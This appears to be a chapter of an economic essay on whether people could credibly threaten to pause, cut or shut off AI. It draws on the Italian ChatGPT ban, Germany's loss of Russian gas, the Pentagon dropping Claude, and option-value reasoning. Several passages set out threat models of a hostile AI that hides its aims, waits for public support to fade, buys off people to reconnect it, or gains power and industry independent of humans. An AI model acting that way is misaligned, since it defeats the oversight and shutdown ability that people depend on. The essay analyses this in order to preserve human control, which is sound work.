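People could pause developing new AI without withdrawing support from the systems they already have. Users would miss out on whatever better models could have done for them, and investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of such models would lose money. Some of the chips that now train models could serve existing users instead.

The main burden of replacing one model with another, as in the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude, is the work of switching. Engineers have to adapt software to the new model and test it, and staff have to learn how the model behaves. Switching puts pressure on one developer or removes one AI that behaves badly, but it would not help if the replacement had the same fault.

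If people reduced the amount of AI in use, for example by halving the electricity that AI data centres could draw, they could give up the least valuable uses first. Hospitals could keep their AI while advertisers lost theirs. People would therefore lose more from each cut than from the one before.

Shutting off all AI would leave people with no other AI to switch to. Data centres also run websites, payments and email, so cutting their power without first separating out the AI would shut down those services too. The emergency measures Vermeer examined for use against a rogue AI would do even wider damage.

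The acts that require less sacrifice from people also take less away from AI. An AI that wanted to grow would have reason to dislike a pause, but only a reduction or a shutdown would threaten what AI systems as a group already had.

### When people lost access

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to measure what programmers lost. They studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four workdays before the ban began and the four after.

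The ban had no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of the Italians' work, though they closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two workdays after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, or that it had distracted them.

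*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban for longer, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Without ChatGPT, Italian programmers' productivity fell by 6.4%, measured by the projects they started and the code they saved or submitted. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Beginners' productivity fell the most, although they had seemed to benefit in the four-day comparison.

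Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their study covers a longer period, so it is the better guide to the effects of a lasting loss. But Italian programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. Some probably also got around the ban with software that hid their location. Both studies therefore measured something closer to the effect of replacing one model than the effect of shutting off AI.

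Investors reacted more strongly. During the ban, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where one of the researchers works. Small and new firms did worse than large, established ones. A month without ChatGPT can't explain a gap this large by itself. If a company's shares cost 15 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, or other bad news may have hit the same firms.

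ChatGPT has also broken down by accident. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined trading on American stock exchanges during these outages. Eight major outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted about two hours on average, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume was about 10% below its usual level. It began to fall markedly only after about half an hour, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. Volume fell most for companies that had just published news.

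Some investors may have waited and traded later, so lower trading volume is not necessarily a loss. The eight outages also lasted only about sixteen hours in total.

The 2023 studies show little about how much people depend on AI today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and few organisations had rebuilt their work around it. By August 2025, 37% of American workers used generative AI, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). Programmers have since begun to hand whole tasks to AI agents.

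*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which eleven frequent chatbot users in South Korea were asked to avoid chatbots for four working days and write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. The researchers excluded one person who did not follow the instructions. The other ten, six of whom were students, wrote 200 entries.

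Participants postponed some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. Some worked overtime. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and one student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. But several understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and felt the results were more their own. Two found that asking other people helped more than asking a chatbot.

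The diary study covered only ten people, all of whom already relied heavily on chatbots, so it can't be used to estimate how dependent workers are in general. The results are also hard to interpret because participants went without AI for only four days. They could postpone work until afterwards, which hid some of the disruption, but they had no time to relearn skills or reorganise their work, which would have reduced it. The people they worked with still had AI, so the study didn't test what happens when a whole workplace or supply chain loses it at once.

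### How much AI adds to finished work

AI can greatly speed up one task while adding much less to the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub programmers as they adopted successive AI tools, and compared each with a similar programmer from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. Agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

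The number of projects that programmers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but the total time people spent on new apps did not, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release, which limits how much faster coding can help.

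If withdrawing AI simply reversed these gains, programmers would make about 64% fewer commits but publish only about 23% fewer releases. The loss could be larger, because programmers who had stopped writing code by hand might be slower than they were before AI, and they would have to maintain a great deal of code that no person had written. The loss would matter less if the missing releases were mostly apps that hardly anyone used. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

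Software is also where generative AI has advanced furthest, so most other industries would probably lose less. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Just under 70% of their firms used AI, but 89% said it had not affected productivity.

This may change as firms learn to use AI well. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that for every dollar firms spend on new equipment and software, they are likely to spend nine or ten on things like training staff and redesigning their work. Productivity can fall while they make these changes and rise later. If he is right, firms would lose unusually little by withdrawing now. In a few years, they would lose the gains they had waited for and would have wasted much of the money they spent on reorganising.

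### The cost of stopping construction

Much of AI's current contribution to the economy comes from building it. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Business investment grew at 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, told a Senate committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026 (Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). That is roughly 2% of American GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad.

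These figures overstate what Americans would lose if construction stopped, because much of the equipment is imported and imports do not count towards GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. Foreign chipmakers would therefore bear much of the loss. The calculation leaves out data centre and power station construction, which employs local workers.

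Other estimates of AI's contribution to growth are higher. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% growth after allowing for imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). An investment firm's estimate is higher still, according to the title of EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

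Without the boom, other industries would have grown faster. According to Fortune (2025), the Harvard economist Jason Furman reasoned that lower interest rates and electricity prices might, very roughly, have made up for half of what AI added to growth in early 2025. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, adds that AI projects are taking workers and materials from other builders. Investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. If AI construction stopped, other firms could hire the workers and buy the chips it now uses, but this would take time.

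The financial damage could come faster. Baker thinks that consumer spending has grown mainly because share prices have risen, and that AI is largely responsible, so a collapse in AI shares would hurt shops and restaurants too. Technology companies have also begun to borrow heavily. Myers West cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI companies will issue more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. OpenAI has agreed to more than $1 trillion of deals with chipmakers and data centre companies, some of which own part of OpenAI or have agreed to invest in it. If OpenAI could not pay, several of these companies would be in trouble at once. Wells describes how investors might then have to sell other assets, which would spread the losses to pension funds and insurers.

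If AI shares halved in value, people could still use AI, because the data centres would still stand and new owners could run them. Central banks could respond to such a crash by cutting interest rates and lending to banks, but they could not replace the work AI had been doing if it stopped. A pause in development would cause mainly financial losses, while a complete shutdown would cause financial losses and the loss of that work at once.

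Investment figures are also a poor guide to how much people would miss AI's services, because spending today reflects what investors expect AI to do later. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that firms usually invest in technologies of this kind before measurable productivity gains appear.

### How Germany managed without Russian gas

Economists have a method for estimating how much a country would lose without an important input, and they tested it in 2022. Germany was buying more than half its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine that February. Less than two weeks later, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that ending all energy imports from Russia would reduce German GDP by between 0.5% and 3%.

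Bachmann and colleagues first worked out how much gas Germany would lack. Other suppliers could replace a little of the lost gas, and power stations could burn coal instead, which left a shortfall of about 30% of normal gas consumption. A detailed model of trade between industries and countries then gave a loss of only 0.2–0.3% of GDP. To be cautious, they also used a simpler model in which gas was very hard to replace, which gave a loss of 2.2%, and added a margin for effects that neither model covered.

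The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an input can be replaced. For gas, it is the percentage by which firms cut their use of gas relative to other inputs when gas becomes 1% more expensive relative to them. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, show that even a small elasticity greatly reduces the loss of output. Suppose gas accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and its supply falls by 20%. If nothing can replace gas, the elasticity is zero and output also falls by 20%. Output falls by 2.7% if the elasticity is 0.05, and by 0.2% if it is 1.

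Engineers often underestimate this flexibility, because a single factory may have none. A chemical plant may be unable to make ammonia without gas, but its customers can import ammonia. Flexibility also grows with time. A German firm converted a glass furnace from gas to oil, which nobody could have done overnight.

Many people thought the forecast was reckless. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that stopping Russian gas could destroy the economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to use mathematical models in this way. *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs, 2022) put the likely loss at between 3.2% and 8% of GDP, and some forecasts went as high as 12%.

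Germany did not impose an embargo, but Russia began to cut deliveries sharply in June 2022 and closed the main pipeline at the end of August. The following winter, Germans used about 20% less gas than usual. Production in industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but this did not reduce output in the rest of industry. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 and then shrank slightly for two quarters.

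Nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, so we can't tell exactly what it lost from these figures. As Moll and colleagues point out, a loss of 12% would mean the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is absurd. But we can't use the same reasoning to tell a loss of 1% from one of 4%. Moll and Schularick were also assessing their own forecast, though they were right that the damage would be manageable, and the predictions of collapse were wrong.

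In his *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) gives part of the credit to good policy. Forecasts like this assume that people still have a reason to save gas, and high prices gave them one.

Moll and colleagues think fear of the cost of losing Russian gas made the German government softer on Russia than it needed to be. They calculate that Germany could have stopped buying the gas at the end of March 2022 and still finished the following winter with its gas stores about a quarter full. If people overestimate what withdrawing their support from AI would cost them, they may likewise give up leverage they have.

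### The same method applied to AI

The calculation for AI needs three numbers: the share *a* of all costs that goes to AI, the fraction *m* of AI that remains after the cut, and the elasticity of substitution σ. If output was 1 before the cut, afterwards it is

[(1 − a) + a·m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 1/((1 − a) + a/m). If AI accounts for 2% of costs and people cut it by 90%, output falls to 1/(0.98 + 0.2), or about 0.85, of its original level. The table also shows the loss of output for smaller cuts and for an economy where AI accounts for 20% of costs.

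| AI that remains (m) | 2% of costs, elasticity 0.5 | 2% of costs, elasticity 2 | 20% of costs, elasticity 0.5 | 20% of costs, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 17% | 11% |
| 10% | 15% | 3% | 64% | 25% |

A 2% share is a rough guess at the present. CFO Dive reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts $2.52 trillion of worldwide spending on AI in 2026, or about 2% of world output. Much of this pays for construction, so it overstates what people spend on using AI. But spending also understates how much people rely on AI, because many use it for free and, as Myers West notes, companies are subsidising the price of AI models. A 20% share describes a possible future in which AI does much of the economy's work.

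Small cuts in AI use do about the same harm whether or not AI is easy to replace, because people can give up the uses they value least. This is a good argument for having ways to reduce AI use gradually, but it assumes that users compete for the AI that remains, as Germans did for gas. If officials instead chose who kept AI and chose badly, even a small cut could do serious harm.

Germany's experience is less reassuring about deep cuts, because it replaced much of its Russian gas with gas from elsewhere and its total use fell by only about a fifth. In Moll and colleagues' example with an elasticity of 0.05, a 20% cut would reduce output by 2.7%, while a 90% cut would reduce it by about 87%. A country that shut off AI on its own could import goods made with AI abroad, but this would not be possible if every country shut it off.

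The formula stops making sense if people shut off AI completely. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would fall to zero, yet the world economy ran without ChatGPT until November 2022. With an elasticity of 2, a total shutdown would cut output by about 4% if AI accounted for 2% of costs, and by 36% if it accounted for 20%. The elasticity probably rises over time. In the first days, hospitals and banks that relied on AI might have no replacement for it. Over months, they could hire people, bring back older software and drop services they could no longer provide.

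Demirer and colleagues' elasticity estimate of 0.25 for software describes how poorly extra code from AI makes up for a shortage of human reviewers. It doesn't settle which elasticity to use for a loss of AI. Programmers who lost AI could still write code themselves, so AI would be easier to replace than human reviewers are.

People would learn how replaceable AI was from a partial cut. Moll and colleagues explain that the loss depends on how much total spending on the scarce input rises. If a 30% cut in gas imports raised spending on them from 1.2% to 4.8% of all national spending, the loss would be about 1%. Similarly, if people cut back slightly on AI and its price shot up, they would know that a deeper cut would be expensive.

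All these losses are relative to an economy that already has AI, whereas Mohseni measures the cost of failed talks only by how far people fall below their position before AI. If AI had raised output by 5% and a sudden shutdown then cut it by 15%, output would end up about 11% lower than before AI. People could end up worse off than before AI if they had lost the skills to work without it.

Time can therefore make withdrawal easier or harder. People who know months ahead that they will lose AI can prepare, but if they carry on as usual, they will probably come to rely on it more. Bachmann and colleagues warned in 2022 that German firms might put off adapting because they expected the government to rescue them. They advised the government to pay extra for new gas terminals to open early, and to treat the expense as an insurance premium, since the terminals would be of little use if the gas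 kept flowing. A hospital that relies on AI could similarly keep paying staff who can schedule operations and read scans without it.

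## Would people use leverage that is costly to themselves?

A hospital that keeps enough trained staff to manage without AI loses less if it has to give AI up, so others are more likely to believe its threat to stop using it. A threat influences only those who expect it to be carried out. If people could not bear to cut AI off, an AI with its own aims, or a company that ran one, could ignore their threats. People would then have no leverage in practice, even though AI still depended on their electricity and repairs.

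### When a costly threat is believable

Economists call a threat credible if the person making it would still want to carry it out after the other side refused to give way. Suppose withdrawing support from AI would cost people C, giving in would cost them L, and withdrawal has a probability q of preventing L. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if q × L is greater than C. In the earlier example, a sudden 90% cut in AI reduces output by 15%. If giving in would cost people 20% of output, withdrawal is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above 75%.

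An opponent who understands this can keep each demand small. If each demand takes 1% of what people have left, avoiding any single one isn't worth the 15% they would lose by withdrawing. After seventeen demands they have lost more than they would have by withdrawing, and after thirty they have lost 26%. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics". People who foresaw the whole series would have good reason to refuse the first demand, but they would have to be confident that more were coming.

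A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the people making it. Workers lose wages when they strike, yet employers take strike threats seriously, partly because unions have carried them out before. Angry workers may also strike when they would lose more than they gain, and an employer can't be sure in advance how angry they are. But a union can decide for its members and support them while they are out, and the countries and companies that supply AI have no such body. Each would prefer that someone else take the losses from cutting AI off.

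### From Butler to Joy

The idea that people might be unable to stop machines they depended on is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine at once in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, it would prove that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

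Butler developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned advanced machinery. A scholar there had written that "man must suffer terribly on ceasing to benefit the machines". He expected people to go extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and the knowledge of how to make more, so he advised destroying only the machines they could do without. After a civil war that halved the population, the country got rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler was partly joking, but he saw that people could give up some machines even if they couldn't survive without any.

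In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose letter bombs had killed three people and injured 23. Kaczynski argued that machines could gain power without seizing it. People would never deliberately hand it over, but they would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society was too complicated for humans to run. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

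Joy found some merit in the passage, although he considered Kaczynski criminally insane and one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy proposed that people stop developing the most dangerous technologies. This fits the argument that if people will be unable to switch something off later, they have to act before they depend on it.

"Suicide" is much too strong a word for giving up AI today, since most people lived without it a few years ago. The passage also considers only a complete shutdown. People who could not survive without any AI might still manage with half as much, so they could credibly threaten to halve it even if they could not credibly threaten to end it.

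### The Pentagon gives up Claude

In 2026 the US government stopped using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that its armed forces relied on during a war. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Staff used it to analyse information, write software and help plan operations. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said it was more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not launch weapons.

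Anthropic would not let customers use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon says that the armed forces must be free to use technology for all lawful purposes, and that a supplier who restricts them is inserting itself into the chain of command. Anthropic says that its two exceptions did not concern operational decisions and that it could not in good conscience drop them.

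On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries, and made this formal in early March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude on classified networks within hours of Hegseth's first announcement.

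Many users did not want to stop using Claude. Air Force Times reported in March that some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The armed forces were still using Claude in the conflict with Iran, and on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to begin replacing it there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

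A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. But the new model had to pass security reviews, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence and targeting. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn also expected more errors at first, because users had learned to check for Claude's typical mistakes and the new model would make different ones.

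The change went faster than Saunders had suggested. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael as saying that Maven's users liked the new versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in calling the switch a success, and the work had run slightly past the six-month deadline. But even if he was somewhat optimistic, the armed forces had replaced most of their use of Claude in little more than half a year.

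*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government was divided, and a Pentagon official reaffirmed the policy after remarks by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 25 September a different court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

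### A change of supplier

The government carried out its threat in wartime, even though doing so made things somewhat harder for its own staff, so a large organisation can give up an AI model that its users prefer. The threat was originally meant to make Anthropic drop its restrictions, but Anthropic kept them, even though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. People who cut off an AI might likewise suffer the loss without changing what the AI or its owners do.

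The staff who delayed the switch also show that a government ordering people to stop using AI depends on those same people to carry out the order. If they expect the dispute to end soon, they have good reason to wait. An opponent who knew this might doubt that even a sincere order would take effect.

The case is much weaker evidence about giving up AI altogether, because the Pentagon replaced one supplier with others. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI platform at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that his team could not bring him work unless they had run it through AI at least once. The defence company Lockheed Martin expected minimal disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. The threat to drop Claude was credible largely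 because there were other models to use, and there would be none if the threat were to drop all AI.

The government also worried about suppliers' leverage over it. The majority of the appeals court accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important military operations fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael similarly called it a mistake to have relied on one model. Using several models protects the Pentagon if one supplier withdraws its service, but it would not help if the Pentagon needed to stop using AI altogether. It might make stopping harder by leading staff to use AI for more of their work.

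### What people gave up in 2020

People have accepted large losses at short notice when danger seemed near. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders to slow the spread of COVID-19. At the peak, according to UNESCO, school closures kept about nine in ten of the world's students at home. World output fell by about 3% that year, when the International Monetary Fund had expected it to grow by 3.3%. The shortfall was about 6%, though the disease would have caused part of that even if governments had done nothing.

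A loss of 6% is three times the loss calculated from the substitution formula for halving AI use when AI makes up 2% of costs and is hard to replace. Before the pandemic, few people expected governments to accept such a loss, so governments' present reluctance to give up AI is poor evidence of what they would do in an emergency.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people stayed at home before anyone ordered them to. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Most of the fall came from customers' own choices, and many of them were probably afraid of infection.

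That fear is less likely to help with AI. Avoiding a crowded shop lowered a person's own risk of infection, but giving up a chatbot doesn't make them any safer from an AI that other people keep running. Similarly, a government could keep out some infections by closing its borders, but if it shut down its own data centres, it would still be exposed to AI running abroad.

Governments also acted only after the harm was visible. Italy had recorded more than 400 deaths when it announced a national lockdown on 9 March 2020. An AI might give no such warning, especially if it had reason to appear safe, and Kokotajlo's point of no return could pass before anyone had died.

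People's willingness to make sacrifices may also run out. China kept strict COVID controls for almost three years, then abandoned most of them in December 2022, shortly after widespread protests. An AI or its owners could wait for support to fade and, unlike a virus, could offer benefits to anyone who reconnected the AI. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that people would make large sacrifices for some months, but weaker evidence that they would act early or keep AI switched off for years.

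### More than an off switch

People can make a threat more believable by reducing the harm they would suffer from carrying it out. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a system off is often a practical safeguard. It works if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines within their reach, and can stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. But an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to shut down an AI may still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. To make stopping less harmful, the Sienickis suggest independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for changing over.

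Making a shutdown less damaging does not solve every problem the Sienickis describe. Copies of an AI may be running in several countries, or people and other software may already have acted on its output. Someone must also have the authority to order a shutdown and know when to use it. The Sienickis note that automatic limits can respond to a warning sign before anyone fully understands the problem. Such limits would also make a threat more credible, because nobody would need the courage to carry it out at the time. But they would also cause more false alarms, each of which would interrupt a service that people needed.

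### Smaller cuts

Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that breaking a threat into small steps can make it more believable. The American car workers' union used this approach in 2023. It had about 146,000 members at three companies and a strike fund of $825 million, from which it paid each striker $500 a week. If all of them had gone on strike, the fund would have lasted about eleven weeks. The union instead began with about 13,000 workers at three plants, whom it could have paid for more than two years, and called out more as talks went on. After about six weeks it won pay rises of 25% over the life of the new contracts.

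People could cut AI's electricity by 5%, then by 10%, and stop when they got what they wanted. Each cut would do people little harm, and carrying it out would make the threat of the next one more believable. But a small cut also does little harm to the AI, and a slow series of cuts would give a hostile AI time to find other sources of power. This approach therefore suits a dispute with a company much better than an emergency.

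Gradual cuts would need preparation. Data centre operators would have to keep hospitals' computing separate from advertisers', and officials would have to decide whose service to cut first. The operators would pay for the equipment and probably pass the expense on to customers, while low-priority users would bear most of the cuts. A 2025 Texas law already requires new data centres and other very large electricity users to be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency. But the law is meant to protect the grid, and a data centre can comply while still running AI by switching to its own generators.

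### Limits on growth

Limiting AI's growth before limiting its use would let people keep the services they already have. People should find this easier to accept, because they generally mind losing something more than never getting it. It would also make a later withdrawal less damaging, because the same cut does far more damage once AI makes up a larger share of an economy's costs.

Investors, chipmakers, construction workers and future users of better AI would bear much of the loss from a limit on AI's growth, as they would from a pause in development. Governments would also have to pay inspectors to check chips and power use. A country that limited growth on its own might fall behind its rivals, and pressure to lift the limit would grow as the gap widened. A limit on chips would not stop people from becoming more dependent on AI, because better software could let the same chips do more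 of people's work.

### Fallback systems and retained skills

A fallback helps only if it does not fail along with the system it replaces. If a hospital's main AI and its backup run in the same data centre, a power cut will stop both. If they use models from the same developer, both may have the same fault. To withdraw from AI altogether, the hospital would need a backup that used no AI, such as older software or trained staff with paper records. It would also have to practise the changeover, because an untested plan may leave out something essential.

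Skills are hard to keep in reserve. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one growth of the type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole fall. If AI explains much of it, even experienced specialists can lose some of their ability within months.

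Regular practice would slow this decline, but it would cost money. Suppose a hospital had its doctors read one scan in twenty without AI, and each of these took twice as long. The hospital would have to pay for 5% more time reading scans, and some patients might be at risk if doctors working alone missed more disease. A second reading with AI would reduce that risk but cost more. Organisations sometimes decide that an old skill is worth this trouble. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

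Fallbacks can be useful even if people never withdraw. In Mohseni's bargaining model, people who would lose less from failed talks can hold out for better terms. But these benefits go to everybody, including those who paid nothing for the fallbacks. Keeping extra staff raises a hospital's costs, so competition will tend to eliminate such reserves unless governments require or subsidise them.

Governments solved a similar problem with oil. After Arab producers cut supplies in 1973, a group of importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Members that are net importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. In some countries taxpayers fund the stocks, while in others oil companies hold them and motorists pay through higher prices. A similar rule could require hospitals, banks and power companies to show that they could run essential services without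 AI for a set number of days. Oil keeps for years in a tank, but staff would have to keep practising working without AI, so in that respect this rule would be more expensive to maintain than the oil rule.

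## How should people choose when only one of two mistakes can be undone?

Spare staff, backup systems and limits on AI's growth cost money every year, and people may never need them. The argument for paying anyway is that people can correct only one of the two mistakes they could make about leverage. If they keep AI dependent on them for longer than necessary, they lose some years of the wealth and medicine a more independent AI might have produced, but they can still change their minds. If they give up their leverage too early to an AI with bad goals, they may lose everything, because an AI that runs its own industry might never need people again.

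If only one of two mistakes can be undone, that is a good reason to lean towards caution, but it doesn't determine how much people should give up to be cautious. The argument also assumes that delay can be undone, which isn't true for anyone who dies of a disease while waiting for a cure.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 two papers gave economists a way to measure the value of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. People can build on wild land later, but they can't restore it once they have built on it. Claude Henry studied the same kind of choice in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

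Suppose a government could flood a valley for a dam worth 50. Depending on how much people come to value the wild valley, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 90 or nothing. On average it is worth 45, so a government that looked only at the average would build. But if it waits a year and finds out, it can keep the valley if it is worth 90 and build the dam if it isn't. That gives an average of 70, so waiting is better than building now as long as it costs less than 20.

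Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for planners who don't mind taking risks. They called the extra worth of the reversible choice "quasi-option value", which many writers shorten to "option value".

Waiting has this value only if the government learns something about the valley during the year that could change its decision, and can still choose at the end. If a flood would destroy the valley anyway, or if the government would build regardless of what it learned, it gains nothing by waiting.

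### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to leverage over AI. Suppose that letting leverage lapse would be ruinous with probability *p*, at a loss of *L*. Keeping it for one more period costs *c*, and if there is a danger, people discover it during that period with probability *q*. If they discover it, they keep their leverage and avoid the loss. If there are no false alarms, keeping leverage is worthwhile when

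*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*.

If *p* = 5%, *q* = 50% and *L* = 1,000, letting leverage lapse now has an expected loss of 50. Waiting reduces that to 25, because people find half of the dangers in time. They should therefore wait as long as the losses from delay are no more than 25. If those losses are 10, waiting is well worth it.

The answer reverses if waiting has its own 2% chance of an equal loss, perhaps because a less careful country builds a dangerous AI in the meantime. That adds 20 to the expected loss from waiting, bringing it to 30. The table shows how this and other changes to the original example, one per row, affect the most that people should give up.

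| Change to the example | Most that people should pay to wait |
|---|---|
| No change | 25 |
| People discover only 10% of dangers | 5 |
| After discovering a danger, people must pay 200 to keep their leverage for good | 20 |
| Leverage has a 70% chance of lapsing during the wait anyway | 7.5 |
| 10% of safe AIs set off a false alarm, which costs 100 in lost benefits | 15.5 |
| Waiting has its own 2% chance of an equal loss | 5 |

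An AI that hides its aims lowers *q*, and companies that automate mines and chip plants during the wait make it more likely that people will lose their leverage anyway. A government that wants a useful pause therefore has to both fund ways of testing AI and slow the automation of the work that leverage depends on.

Under the formula, people should eventually stop waiting, because each search that finds no danger gives them less reason to fear one. In the example, *p* falls from 5% to about 2.6% after one period without a discovery, and to 1.3% after two. The largest loss they should accept for another period falls from 25 to 13, and then to 6.5. If they lose 10 in each period, they should keep their leverage for two periods and then let it go, assuming that the second search is as good as the first.

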